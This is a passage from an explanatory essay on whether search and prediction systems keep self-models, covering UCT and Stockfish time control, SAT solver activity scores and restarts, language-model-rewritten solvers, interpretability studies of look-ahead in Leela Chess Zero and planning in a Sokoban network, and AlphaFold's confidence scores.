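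They tested this in a modified version of Pachi, a strong Go program of the time, on a 9 × 9 board. With 10,000 simulations per move, the version with the new rule won 64% of its games against the version with UCT. They played 1,000 games at each setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they used neither Pachi's strongest search method nor a full-sized board, and the program had no neural network of the kind that later changed computer Go. The result shows that using statistics on the search better can make a program stronger, but not how much today's programs would gain.

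Alexander Tuisov's *Search as Computation Allocation*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, explains how two approximations lead from the value of computation to UCT. First, UCT looks only for the best move at the position it has reached. A simulation deep in the tree matters only if it can change the move the program finally plays, but UCT does not account for how likely that is. Second, UCT adds a bonus for moves with few simulations instead of calculating the expected improvement.

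Tuisov also shows that a program should not choose computations only by how much information they give. Suppose it has to guess whether each of two statements is true. The first is equally likely to be true or false, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1. Finding out the first gives one bit of information but reduces the average penalty by only 0.005. Finding out the second gives less than half a bit but reduces the average penalty by 0.1, twenty times as much. Changing the penalties can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

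The paper extends the analysis to route-finding. The A* method examines the partial route with the lowest g + h, where g is the length so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. Weighted A* uses g + w·h instead. Tuisov derives this rule from the value of computation, assuming that every step costs the same, that the program already has one complete route, and that examining a partial route reveals the best way to finish it. The right w then depends on how h tends to err. A program with a well-chosen w uses a fact about its own reliability, but it stores only that number. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well these assumptions fit real searches.

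### Working to a clock

In a game, a program must also decide how much computation to save for the next move. In the Go experiment, the program received N simulations for each move, and if it stopped with N_u unused, it had N + N_u for the next. The threshold for stopping therefore represented the value of having one more simulation later. The researchers had no formula for that value, so they played games with different settings and chose 0.000001. Saving simulations helped most with medium-sized budgets. With a small budget, stopping early led to bad moves, and with a large one, the saved simulations added little on later moves.

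Stockfish's source code calculates a target time and an upper limit for each move from the time left on the clock and any time the rules add per move. The program searches in rounds, each deeper than the last. Between rounds, it extends the target if its evaluation of the position has dropped or its preferred move keeps changing, and shortens the target if the same move has stayed on top for many rounds. Stockfish doesn't calculate the value of another round, but these signals are a rough guide to it. Another round is valuable only if it can change the move, and a preferred move that has just changed may well change again.

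### A self-model or a thermostat

The visit counts in UCT, like those in AlphaZero, are a self-model in the minimal sense that they are statistics about the solver's own run. Stockfish's record of how often its preferred move has changed is a self-model in the same sense, because it describes only the current search and affects when the program stops.

The Go program can also be described as a kind of thermostat. It compares an estimate with 0.000001 and continues or stops, much as a thermostat compares a temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It doesn't represent why that figure is the threshold for running another simulation, and if its designers moved it to a harder game, it would keep using the same figure until they changed it. The designers learned how the program behaved by watching it play, and they reduced that knowledge to a constant. The introduction to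 the collection *Metareasoning* describes much richer kinds of self-monitoring, in which a system builds a profile of how its decision methods perform, or works out which part of its reasoning caused a failure. Neither UCT nor Stockfish's clock rule does anything like this.

Russell's Othello program lies somewhere between the two descriptions. It has statistics on how the values it assigns to positions tend to change as it searches deeper. These give it a forecast of what its own search will find, which is more than a count of what it has done. But its designer supplied the forecast, which covers only position values in Othello.

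When people deny that a chess program has a model of itself, they usually seem to mean something more than a visit count. Treating a visit count as a self-model would not do much to support the claim that strong reasoning needs one, because the claim would then be easy to satisfy and much less interesting. It might still be false, since a program can search every line to a fixed depth and stop without consulting any record of its run. Such a program does a lot of unnecessary computation, as the Othello games show, but a faster computer can make up for some of it.

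These programs also provide an answer to one argument for the middle form of the claim, which is that something in an agent has to weigh the benefit of thinking against the resources it takes. The Go program does this by comparing two numbers.

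## SAT solvers and the statistics they keep on their own run

SAT solvers work on the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to determine whether a logical formula can be true. They keep many more figures about their own search than a Go program, which uses only a few before it stops. Some solvers restart their search hundreds of times a second based on those figures.

The formula consists of variables, each true or false, and clauses. A clause is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or", and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true item. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, so 300 variables have more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet *SAT solving techniques* (Abraham, 2018) notes that the best solvers handle industrial problems with over a million variables and ten million clauses.

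### A formula worked by hand

In the following formula, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

1. ¬a ∨ b
2. ¬c ∨ d
3. ¬b ∨ ¬e ∨ f
4. ¬f ∨ g
5. ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g

Most leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver makes a *decision*, which is a guess at the value of one variable, and then works out what follows, a step called *propagation*. If all but one of the items in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Each decision opens a new level.

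| Level | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is true | b is true (clause 1) |
| 2 | c is true | d is true (clause 2) |
| 3 | e is true | f is true (clause 3), so g is true (clause 4) |

Now b, f and g are all true, which makes clause 5 false. This is a *conflict*. A simpler method would undo the last guess and try e as false, but CDCL first looks for the cause. Clause 5 fails because b, f and g are all true, but g is true only because f is, so b and f can't both be true. The solver adds this as clause 6, the *learned clause* ¬b ∨ ¬f.

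The variables in clause 6 come from levels 1 and 3, so the guess about c had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore *backjumps* to level 1 and drops the decisions about e and c. Variable b is still true there, so clause 6 makes f false and clause 3 makes e false. The solver can then set g and c to true, d follows, and every clause holds. If a solver reaches a conflict with no decisions left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

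Clauses 1 to 5 contain no information about the solver, as a closed domain requires. Clause 6 is less clear-cut, since it is on the list only because this solver happened to guess a, c and e. But it follows from clauses 4 and 5, so it is a fact about the formula, and any other solver could add it to its own list.

### What solvers have proved

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, have the same colour. The researchers gave each number a variable that is true for red, and each triple two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ rules out three blues, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ rules out three reds. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to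 7,825. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts and solved them in two days on 800 processor cores.

The proof came to 200 terabytes. No person could read it, but a fairly simple program can check it, because it is essentially a list of learned clauses. To check clause 6 in the example above, the program assumes that b and f are true and finds that clause 4 then makes g true while clause 5 makes it false. A proof of unsatisfiability ends when it reaches a contradiction without any assumptions. SAT Competition's *Output Format* now requires every solver in the main track of the field's regular contest to write such a proof. The checker doesn't need anything else the solver recorded during its run.

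In 2024, Heule and Manfred Scheucher also used a SAT solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. Mathematicians already had an arrangement of 29 points without one, so 30 is the exact number. The computation took 17,300 processor hours and ended a line of research that began in the 1930s. In both cases, people translated the question into clauses, which took a good deal of geometry for the hexagon, and only the search was superhuman.

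### Activity scores and restarts

The decisions in the worked example were arbitrary, but on a hard formula the order of decisions matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024) ran Kissat-MAB, the 2021 main track winner, 100 times on each formula, starting each run with a different random order of variables. For a third of the satisfiable formulas, at least one of these orders made the solver 32 times faster or more. The solver has to find a good order as it runs, because the formula doesn't provide one.

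It does this mainly with *activity scores*. After each conflict, the solver adds a point to every variable involved and reduces the value of older points. In the example, b, f and g would each gain a point, so the solver would try g before c after the backjump. If all scores shrink by 5% at each conflict, a point from 50 conflicts ago is worth about 0.08.

Solvers also rate each clause they learn by its *literal block distance*, the number of different levels its variables come from. Clause 6 has a distance of 2, because b comes from level 1 and f from level 3. Clauses with a low distance tend to be more useful. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues measured, clauses with distance 3 helped produce new clauses about a quarter as often as those with distance 2, and clauses with distance 7 did so 7% as often. The distance, unlike the clause itself, is a fact about the run, because the same clause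 could have a different distance if the solver had guessed in another order.

The solver Glucose uses these distances to decide when to restart. It does so when

0.8 × L_recent > L_all

where L_recent is the average distance of the last 50 learned clauses and L_all is the average over the whole run. Suppose that L_all is 10. If L_recent is 12, the left side is 9.6 and the search continues. If L_recent rises to 13, the left side is 10.4 and the solver restarts. It takes back all its decisions but keeps the learned clauses, the activity scores and the last value of each variable, which it will try first next time. The rule compares the solver only with itself, so a restart means that the search is going worse than usual for this solver on this formula. Like AlphaZero's visit counts, the two averages are a self-model only in the minimal sense.

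### Learning during the run

Learning-rate branching, which Jia Hui Liang and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats choosing a variable as a learning problem. Suppose the solver learned 20 clauses while a variable had a value, and the variable helped to produce 5 of them. The variable's learning rate for that period is 5/20, or 0.25. The solver then averages this rate with its earlier estimate for the variable. If the earlier estimate was 0.10 and the new rate has a weight of 0.4, the updated estimate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. The solver picks the variable with the highest estimate. It starts with no data on the formula and collects all its data during its own run.

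Other solvers learn which of several methods to use by treating the choice as a bandit problem, much as UCT does with moves. Kissat-MAB uses this approach to choose between two ways of scoring variables. In *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) used it to decide at every restart whether to keep the activity scores or reset them to random values.

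The solver counts a choice as a success if it then learns more clauses per decision than its recent average. For each option, it draws a random number from a distribution with mean s / (s + f), where s and f are the option's successes and failures so far, and takes the option with the higher draw. Draws for options with little data vary widely, so the solver keeps trying them. At each update, it multiplies the old counts by 0.8, so no count can rise above 5.

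They tested this on 500 formulas from Bitcoin mining. MapleSAT normally solved 13 of them, and with the new rule it solved all 500. Without the fading it solved hardly any, because resets looked unhelpful early in the run and the solver stopped trying them. But MapleSAT also solved all 500 with a fixed rule that reset the scores at random in 20% of restarts, and a recent version of Kissat solved them all with no resets added. For these formulas, the solver didn't need to learn from its own history, because a programmer could find a rule that worked by trying a few settings.

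The adaptive rule was more useful on mixed problems. On formulas from the 2022 competition, resetting half the time cut the number MapleSAT solved from 178 to 166, while the adaptive rule kept it at 178. On the 2023 formulas, the adaptive rule raised the number from 144 to 164. With the same rule, CaDiCaL, another leading solver, solved fewer formulas in both years, dropping from 277 to 263 in 2022 and from 253 to 240 in 2023.

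### How much the statistics contribute

In 2011, Hadi Katebi and colleagues removed components of MiniSat, a widely used solver, to measure what each contributed, according to Abraham. Clause learning, which stores facts about the formula, mattered most, followed by activity scores, which store facts about the run. Restarts and an efficient data structure for propagation mattered less but still made a large difference.

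Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of occasionally resetting what a solver has recorded. Without resets, Kissat-MAB solved 272 of 400 formulas from the 2020 competition. It solved 281 when it sometimes replaced its activity scores with random ones, 278 when it did the same with its saved values, and 267 when it sometimes deleted its learned clauses. The researchers tried ten reset frequencies and reported the best, so part of the gains may be luck, but other solvers showed a similar pattern. Most runs included fewer than a dozen resets among many thousands of ordinary restarts. Resetting at every restart made performance much worse.

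Activity scores can therefore help the solver for a while and then slow it down. Liu and colleagues describe an extreme case, due to Marc Vinyals, in which a formula has a hard part and an easy part, either of which is enough to prove it unsatisfiable. The first conflicts come from the hard part and raise the scores of its variables, so the solver returns to the hard part after every restart. A solver with activity scores and ordinary restarts almost always takes time exponential in the size of the formula, while one that randomises its scores at each restart takes only polynomial time. The activity scores slow the solver here even though they correctly record where its conflicts have occurred.

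### Predicting which solver will be fastest

An algorithm portfolio contains several solvers and tries to choose the right one for each formula. The best-known example is SATzilla, which researchers at the University of British Columbia developed in the 2000s. They timed each solver on a large collection of formulas and fitted a statistical model that predicts each solver's running time from features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. If the model predicts 40 seconds for solver A and 900 for solver B, SATzilla runs A. It won several medals in the 2007 SAT Competition.

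A portfolio's predictions about its component solvers are closer to a real self-model than anything in a single solver. If the whole portfolio counts as the solver, it contains and uses information about the strengths and weaknesses of its own parts. That information is specific to those parts, because the predictions would be wrong if someone replaced one of them with a faster program.

Other designs reach high performance without such predictions. With enough processors, one can run several solvers at once and take the first answer. Even a varied set of solvers isn't essential. According to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), the research group won the 2025 parallel track with a simplified solver that it described as "not a portfolio solver".

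The group won the parallel track again in 2026. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that it solved 300 formulas in up to 1,000 seconds each, against 282 for the runner-up. The new entry included Satsuma, which looks for symmetries in the formula. In the Pythagorean problem, for instance, swapping red and blue throughout turns any valid colouring into another, so the solver can fix the colour of one number in advance. The winner of the main track combined Satsuma with Kissat. These results suggest that solvers still have much to gain from better information about the formula, though they don't isolate Satsuma's effect.

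### Language models that rewrite the solver

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to improve the rules by which solvers choose variables and restart. In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2024) first asked a model to write a whole solver and got only a basic search procedure. They then divided an existing solver into nine replaceable functions and had the model rewrite those, keeping changes that made the solver faster on a given set of formulas. The result beat MiniSat on 9 of 12 sets and Kissat on 4. In the later journal version, they report that it beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets and Kissat on 4.

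*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system, AutoModSAT. On 11 sets of formulas, it improved its starting solver by about 40% on a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. It also scored better than versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL with specially tuned settings on 8 of the 11 sets. The solvers it produced were made for particular kinds of formula and, as expected, did not generalize well to others.

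One rule the language model wrote for restarts resembles Glucose's. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the literal block distance. At each new clause, the fast average becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new distance, and the slow one uses 0.99 and 0.01. The solver restarts fully if the ratio of the fast average to the slow one is above 1.2, and partially if it is between 1.0 and 1.2. For example, if both averages are 10 and the next clause has a distance of 20, they become 11 and 10.1. The ratio is then about 1.09, so the solver restarts partially. Sun and colleagues warn that such constants are simply what the language model produced and have no clear interpretation.

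In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language models edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and went through 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, discarding any version that gave a wrong answer or an invalid proof. Its best solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition formulas, which the system had not used for feedback, compared with 334 for the official winner. Both figures come from the researchers' own computers; in the competition itself, the winner solved 327. The 2026 SAT Competition rules, given in *Competition Tracks*, put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate subcategories and exclude them from the regular prizes.

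An outside program can also help with the problem itself. Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026), in *G-RRM*, trained a neural network to propose complete Sudoku solutions and had SAT solvers try the proposed values first. The network solved 91.1% of standard puzzles correctly, and Glucose's median speed-up was 1.7 times. CaDiCaL had no significant speed-up, partly because it spent most of its time on overhead and partly because it kept returning to the suggested values even when they were wrong.

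In AutoSAT, AutoModSAT and SATLUTION, the knowledge of how the solver works is in a separate language model. The language model reads the source code and test results, but the finished solver contains neither and still has only its counts and averages. This supports the view that a SAT solver doesn't need a rich self-model, because it can improve considerably without one. It is weaker evidence that a solver could do without statistics on its run, since the language models kept adding more of them. Yu and colleagues list bandit methods and moving windows of recent results among the techniques their system adopted, although they could not separate the effects of these techniques from those of other changes.

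A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the language model and the solver form one system, which contains a detailed representation of the solver. But the language model represents a different program from itself, just as a human engineer would. For the combined system to have a self-model in the relevant sense, it would also have to represent the part that does the rewriting. SATLUTION has the beginnings of this, because it turns its agents' mistakes into written rules for later rounds. Without the starting rules the researchers wrote, 7 of 20 rounds in an early trial failed and 8 produced much worse solvers, but this doesn't show how much the agents gained from the record of their own mistakes.

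## Whether game-playing networks represent their own future moves

A SAT solver's records are easy to find because someone wrote the code that keeps them, whereas a trained network has no such code to read. Leela Chess Zero's network takes in a chess position, passes it once through 15 layers of arithmetic and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without the tree search that the full program adds, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well below the best players but far above most amateurs. It may do this purely by recognising patterns, or it may have learned to look ahead within that single pass, in which case it holds information about moves it could make later. Information about a solver's own future actions is one of the five kinds of self-model, so the network might have a self-model that nobody designed.

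Researchers have three main ways to check whether a network represents its own future moves. A *probe* is a small separate model that learns to read a fact from the network's internal activity. *Activation patching* replaces part of that activity with activity from a run on a slightly different position. If the output changes a lot, the replaced part carried information that affected the output. *Ablation* sets a part of the network to zero to see what the network can no longer do. A probe shows only that the information is present, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses it.

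### Look-ahead within a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions that are hard to solve without look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each of them at most 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

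In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move to h4 when its only input is the position before the knight moves. Leela's design makes this easier to test because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

In the patching experiment, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move for Leela but had little effect on the smaller network's choice. They then copied Leela's activity for one square from its run on the altered position into its run on the original. At layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1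 − p)), so this would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest reduction among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The second piece of evidence comes from attention heads, which carry information between squares. Leela has 360 of them, each with 4,096 links between pairs of squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

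Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that moves there, which should hide what that piece could do next. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

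A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe could not have computed the answer by itself.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela uses a later move to choose an earlier one in these puzzles. They provide much less evidence about ordinary play, since the filter kept only one puzzle in 40. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, as it did in only 17% of the selected puzzles.

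Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines. The fifth move often affected Leela's choice, and the seventh had a small effect. The results depended heavily on the type of position. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if the line ended in checkmate. Another head mattered more in lines without checkmate.

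Cruz also tested about 600 puzzles in which Leela had two competing first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the network weighs both lines, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. None of these experiments fully describes the algorithm.

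### Finding the winning move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output.

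The look-ahead still seems to work in forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the link in L12H12 also made the winning move less likely, as it did in solved puzzles. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its last layers favour safe play. To test this, they changed the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

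A preference for safety is therefore probably a main cause, though the researchers don't know how the network implements it. The last three layers still improved play overall, adding more than 1,100 rating points in a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they tested the cause in only one.

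### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. It can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. Several research groups have studied a network called DRC, which learned the game by trial and error. It can carry information from one step to the next, but its designers gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

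Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. The correct answers depend on how this agent plays the rest of the level, even when it does not play the best solution. Probes given the network's activity predicted both much better than probes given only the board.

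The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They used the patterns the probes had learned to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add a direction at the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and in other levels it pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size led to the same outcomes in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

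*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies where a DRC network stores its plan and much of how the network builds it. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of a path. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another. If a square has two possible directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect first, although it has no explicit rule that shorter is better.

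Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. Guided by their account, they also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. Their explanation is much fuller than any anyone has for Leela, although 21 of the channels remain hard to interpret.

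### The best move and the network's own move

When Leela represents a rook move two turns ahead, the move may be the best one for whoever has the white pieces, or it may be a prediction of what Leela will play. The best move is the same whoever is playing, but a prediction of Leela's play would have to include any mistakes Leela regularly makes.

The experiment by Jenner and colleagues can't show whether Leela represents its own future moves or just the best moves, because they kept only puzzles in which Leela's move is the best move. Leela's input, like AlphaZero's, distinguishes the player to move from the opponent but doesn't mark either one as Leela.

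The network's training also did little to encourage it to predict its own moves. This version of Leela learned to imitate moves that an earlier Leela network had chosen with the help of search. It could therefore do well by learning which moves a strong search selects, and predicting what it would play in a single pass would not have helped.

The network represents both sides' moves but uses them differently. Patching the square where the opponent's reply lands has little effect unless another important move lands there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Using probes, Cruz could read the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although the opponent's second reply was harder to read than the player's next move after it. The difference in how the network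 uses the moves doesn't distinguish Leela from its opponent, because the two sides switch roles on every turn.

Forgotten puzzles provide better evidence because the network represents the winning line but plays something else, so that line can't be a forecast of what it is about to do. Cruz similarly observed that L12H12 carries information along the best line even in some puzzles where Leela ranks another first move higher.

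However, these cases don't rule out a conditional forecast such as "if I gave up the knight, I would then play the rook to h4". Sandmann and colleagues kept only forgotten puzzles in which Leela would find the rest of the win if someone made the first move for it. The third move is therefore both the best move and the one Leela would play in that position. Separating the two would require lines in which Leela makes its mistake later.

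The Sokoban network comes closer to representing its own actions. Its plan matches what the agent goes on to do, and changing the plan can make the agent take a worse route. By the tests used so far, the network contains information about its future actions and uses it. But the plan predicts the agent's behaviour largely because it causes that behaviour, so it may not need any information about the agent. A shopping list similarly predicts what ends up in the basket, though it needs no information about the shopper and someone else could take it to the shop.

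Two other findings suggest that the Sokoban plan is mostly about the boxes. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network forms a plan on a board with no agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the directions of the boxes influenced behaviour more than the other parts of the plan that it tested. These directions don't include the order in which the agent will move the boxes or how it will walk between them. In one level, the network repeatedly put a box on a target, removed it, and put another box on the same target, a loop that an accurate forecast of its own behaviour would have included.

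The Sokoban network also estimates how well it will do in the rest of the level. Each step carries a small penalty, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. If so, it uses its plan to predict its own result, which is closer to a self-model than the plan alone. But they have not shown this directly, and the network chooses its moves through a separate output.

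In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained separate networks to make forecasts of this kind, predicting an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. For MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor also received the line that MuZero had searched most. For DRC, access to the network's internal activity improved accuracy only moderately. MuZero may still depart from its most-searched line, because it searches again after every move.

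### An experiment that could separate them

None of these studies tests a network in a position where the right move now depends on whether the network will find the best move later. Forgotten puzzles could supply such positions. Suppose move A leads by force to a puzzle that the network would get wrong, and move B leads to a small but safe advantage. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With perfect play, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.7. But if the network will miss the win and draw, A is worth only 0.5 to it, and it would score better with B, provided it averages 0.7 from the safe advantage.

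A network that represents only the best moves should choose A, and one that predicts its own mistake should choose B. Choosing B would not prove that a network has a self-model, because any network might rate the puzzle as dangerous. The experiment therefore needs two networks, where Network 1 fails puzzles of type X but solves those of type Y, and Network 2 does the opposite.

| What the networks represent | Move A leads to type X | Move A leads to type Y |
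|---|---|---|
| Best moves only | Both choose A | Both choose A |
| How hard a puzzle is for any network | Both make the same choice | Both make the same choice |
| Their own later moves | Network 1 chooses B, Network 2 chooses A | Network 1 chooses A, Network 2 chooses B |

Even the last pattern could have a simpler explanation. A network might have learned from lost points that certain positions turn out badly for it, without representing the move it would play there. To check this, researchers could train a probe on the network's activity at the starting position to predict the later mistake. They could then alter that activity so that the probe predicts the winning move instead. If the network switched from B to A, its forecast of its own move would be affecting its choice.

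There is little reason to expect Leela's network to pass this test, since it learned to imitate a search that usually finds the win in forgotten puzzles. A network that always plays in a single pass and learns from its own results would be a better candidate, because it would lose points during training on every line that led to one of its weaknesses.

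## What solvers know about their own errors

DeepMind trained its protein structure predictor, AlphaFold, to predict its own mistakes, which nobody did with Leela's network. With every structure, AlphaFold returns an estimate of how wrong each part is likely to be.

### What AlphaFold receives and returns

AlphaFold receives a protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and, where they exist, the known structures of a few relatives. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. From this input, none of which describes AlphaFold itself, it returns the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

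In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the second version of AlphaFold had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone at CASP14, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. CASP14 was the 2020 round of a blind test that uses structures laboratories have determined but not yet published.

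Accuracy has changed little since then. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) describes a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 was out by then. There was little left to gain on single domains, the parts of a protein that fold independently. In the 2024 round, the field as a whole got the overall fold of every domain right, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025). *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that this success mainly applies to proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure.

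### How AlphaFold estimates its own error

AlphaFold's main confidence score, pLDDT, predicts another score, lDDT, which measures how well a predicted structure preserves the distances between nearby atoms. For each amino acid, lDDT compares the predicted and true distances to all neighbours within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure. The score is the average of the percentages of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 14 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. The percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, so the lDDT is 77.5.

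The training procedure compares each structure AlphaFold predicts with the experimental one to obtain the true lDDT, a measure of local accuracy. A small network attached to the end of AlphaFold learns to predict this score from AlphaFold's internal activity, so it learns from AlphaFold's own errors. When AlphaFold later predicts an unknown structure, the same network supplies the predicted score, called pLDDT.

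A second output, the predicted aligned error, covers each pair of amino acids i and j. It estimates how far j would be from its true position if one lined up the predicted and true structures at i. This is useful for proteins in which a flexible link joins two rigid domains. AlphaFold may predict each domain well but have little information about their relative positions. The predicted error is then low for pairs within a domain and high for pairs across the link. AlphaFold also condenses the pairwise errors into pTM, a single score for the whole structure.

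AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy, called pLDDT scores, are fairly good. Jumper and colleagues compared pLDDT with true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains outside the training data and found a correlation of 0.76. On their best-fit line, a pLDDT of 80 corresponds to a true score of about 79, so AlphaFold is barely overconfident on average. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report a correlation of 0.73 for single amino acids. They take a score above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally correct, and a score above 90 to mean that most side chains also point the right way.

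AlphaFold's designers used its confidence in two ways. They trained five versions of the network, ran all five on each protein and kept the structure with the highest predicted confidence. They also had an early version predict structures for about 356,000 proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions and trained the final version partly on them. The extra data made the final version considerably more accurate, though filtering by confidence was only one part of the procedure. Within a single trained network, however, deleting the part that computes the confidence score, pLDDT, would leave the predicted positions exactly the same.

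### Where the estimates fail

Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold has to return a position for every atom, but it usually gives these regions a low pLDDT. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that a randomly chosen disordered amino acid had a lower score than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time, which made pLDDT competitive with programs built to detect disorder. AlphaFold3 seems less reliable for these regions. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, cites a case in which it wrongly gave an ordered structure to 22% of disordered amino acids. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) warns that AlphaFold3 may predict folded structure that isn't there in regions where AlphaFold2 showed low confidence.

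Some proteins switch between two or more folds. With standard settings, AlphaFold2 tends to return only the dominant one, so researchers vary the related sequences it receives to obtain others. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that, depending on the method, 30% to 49% of the resulting predictions matched neither known fold well. AlphaFold2's confidence scores pLDDT and pTM did not distinguish the good predictions from the bad, and both favoured the dominant fold over correct predictions of the alternative.

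### The solver's weakness or the problem's difficulty

A score can predict AlphaFold's errors without containing much information about AlphaFold. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, so a score based only on the number of known relatives would correlate with its errors to some extent. The results on disorder also support this, since a low pLDDT in a disordered region mostly reflects a property of the protein.

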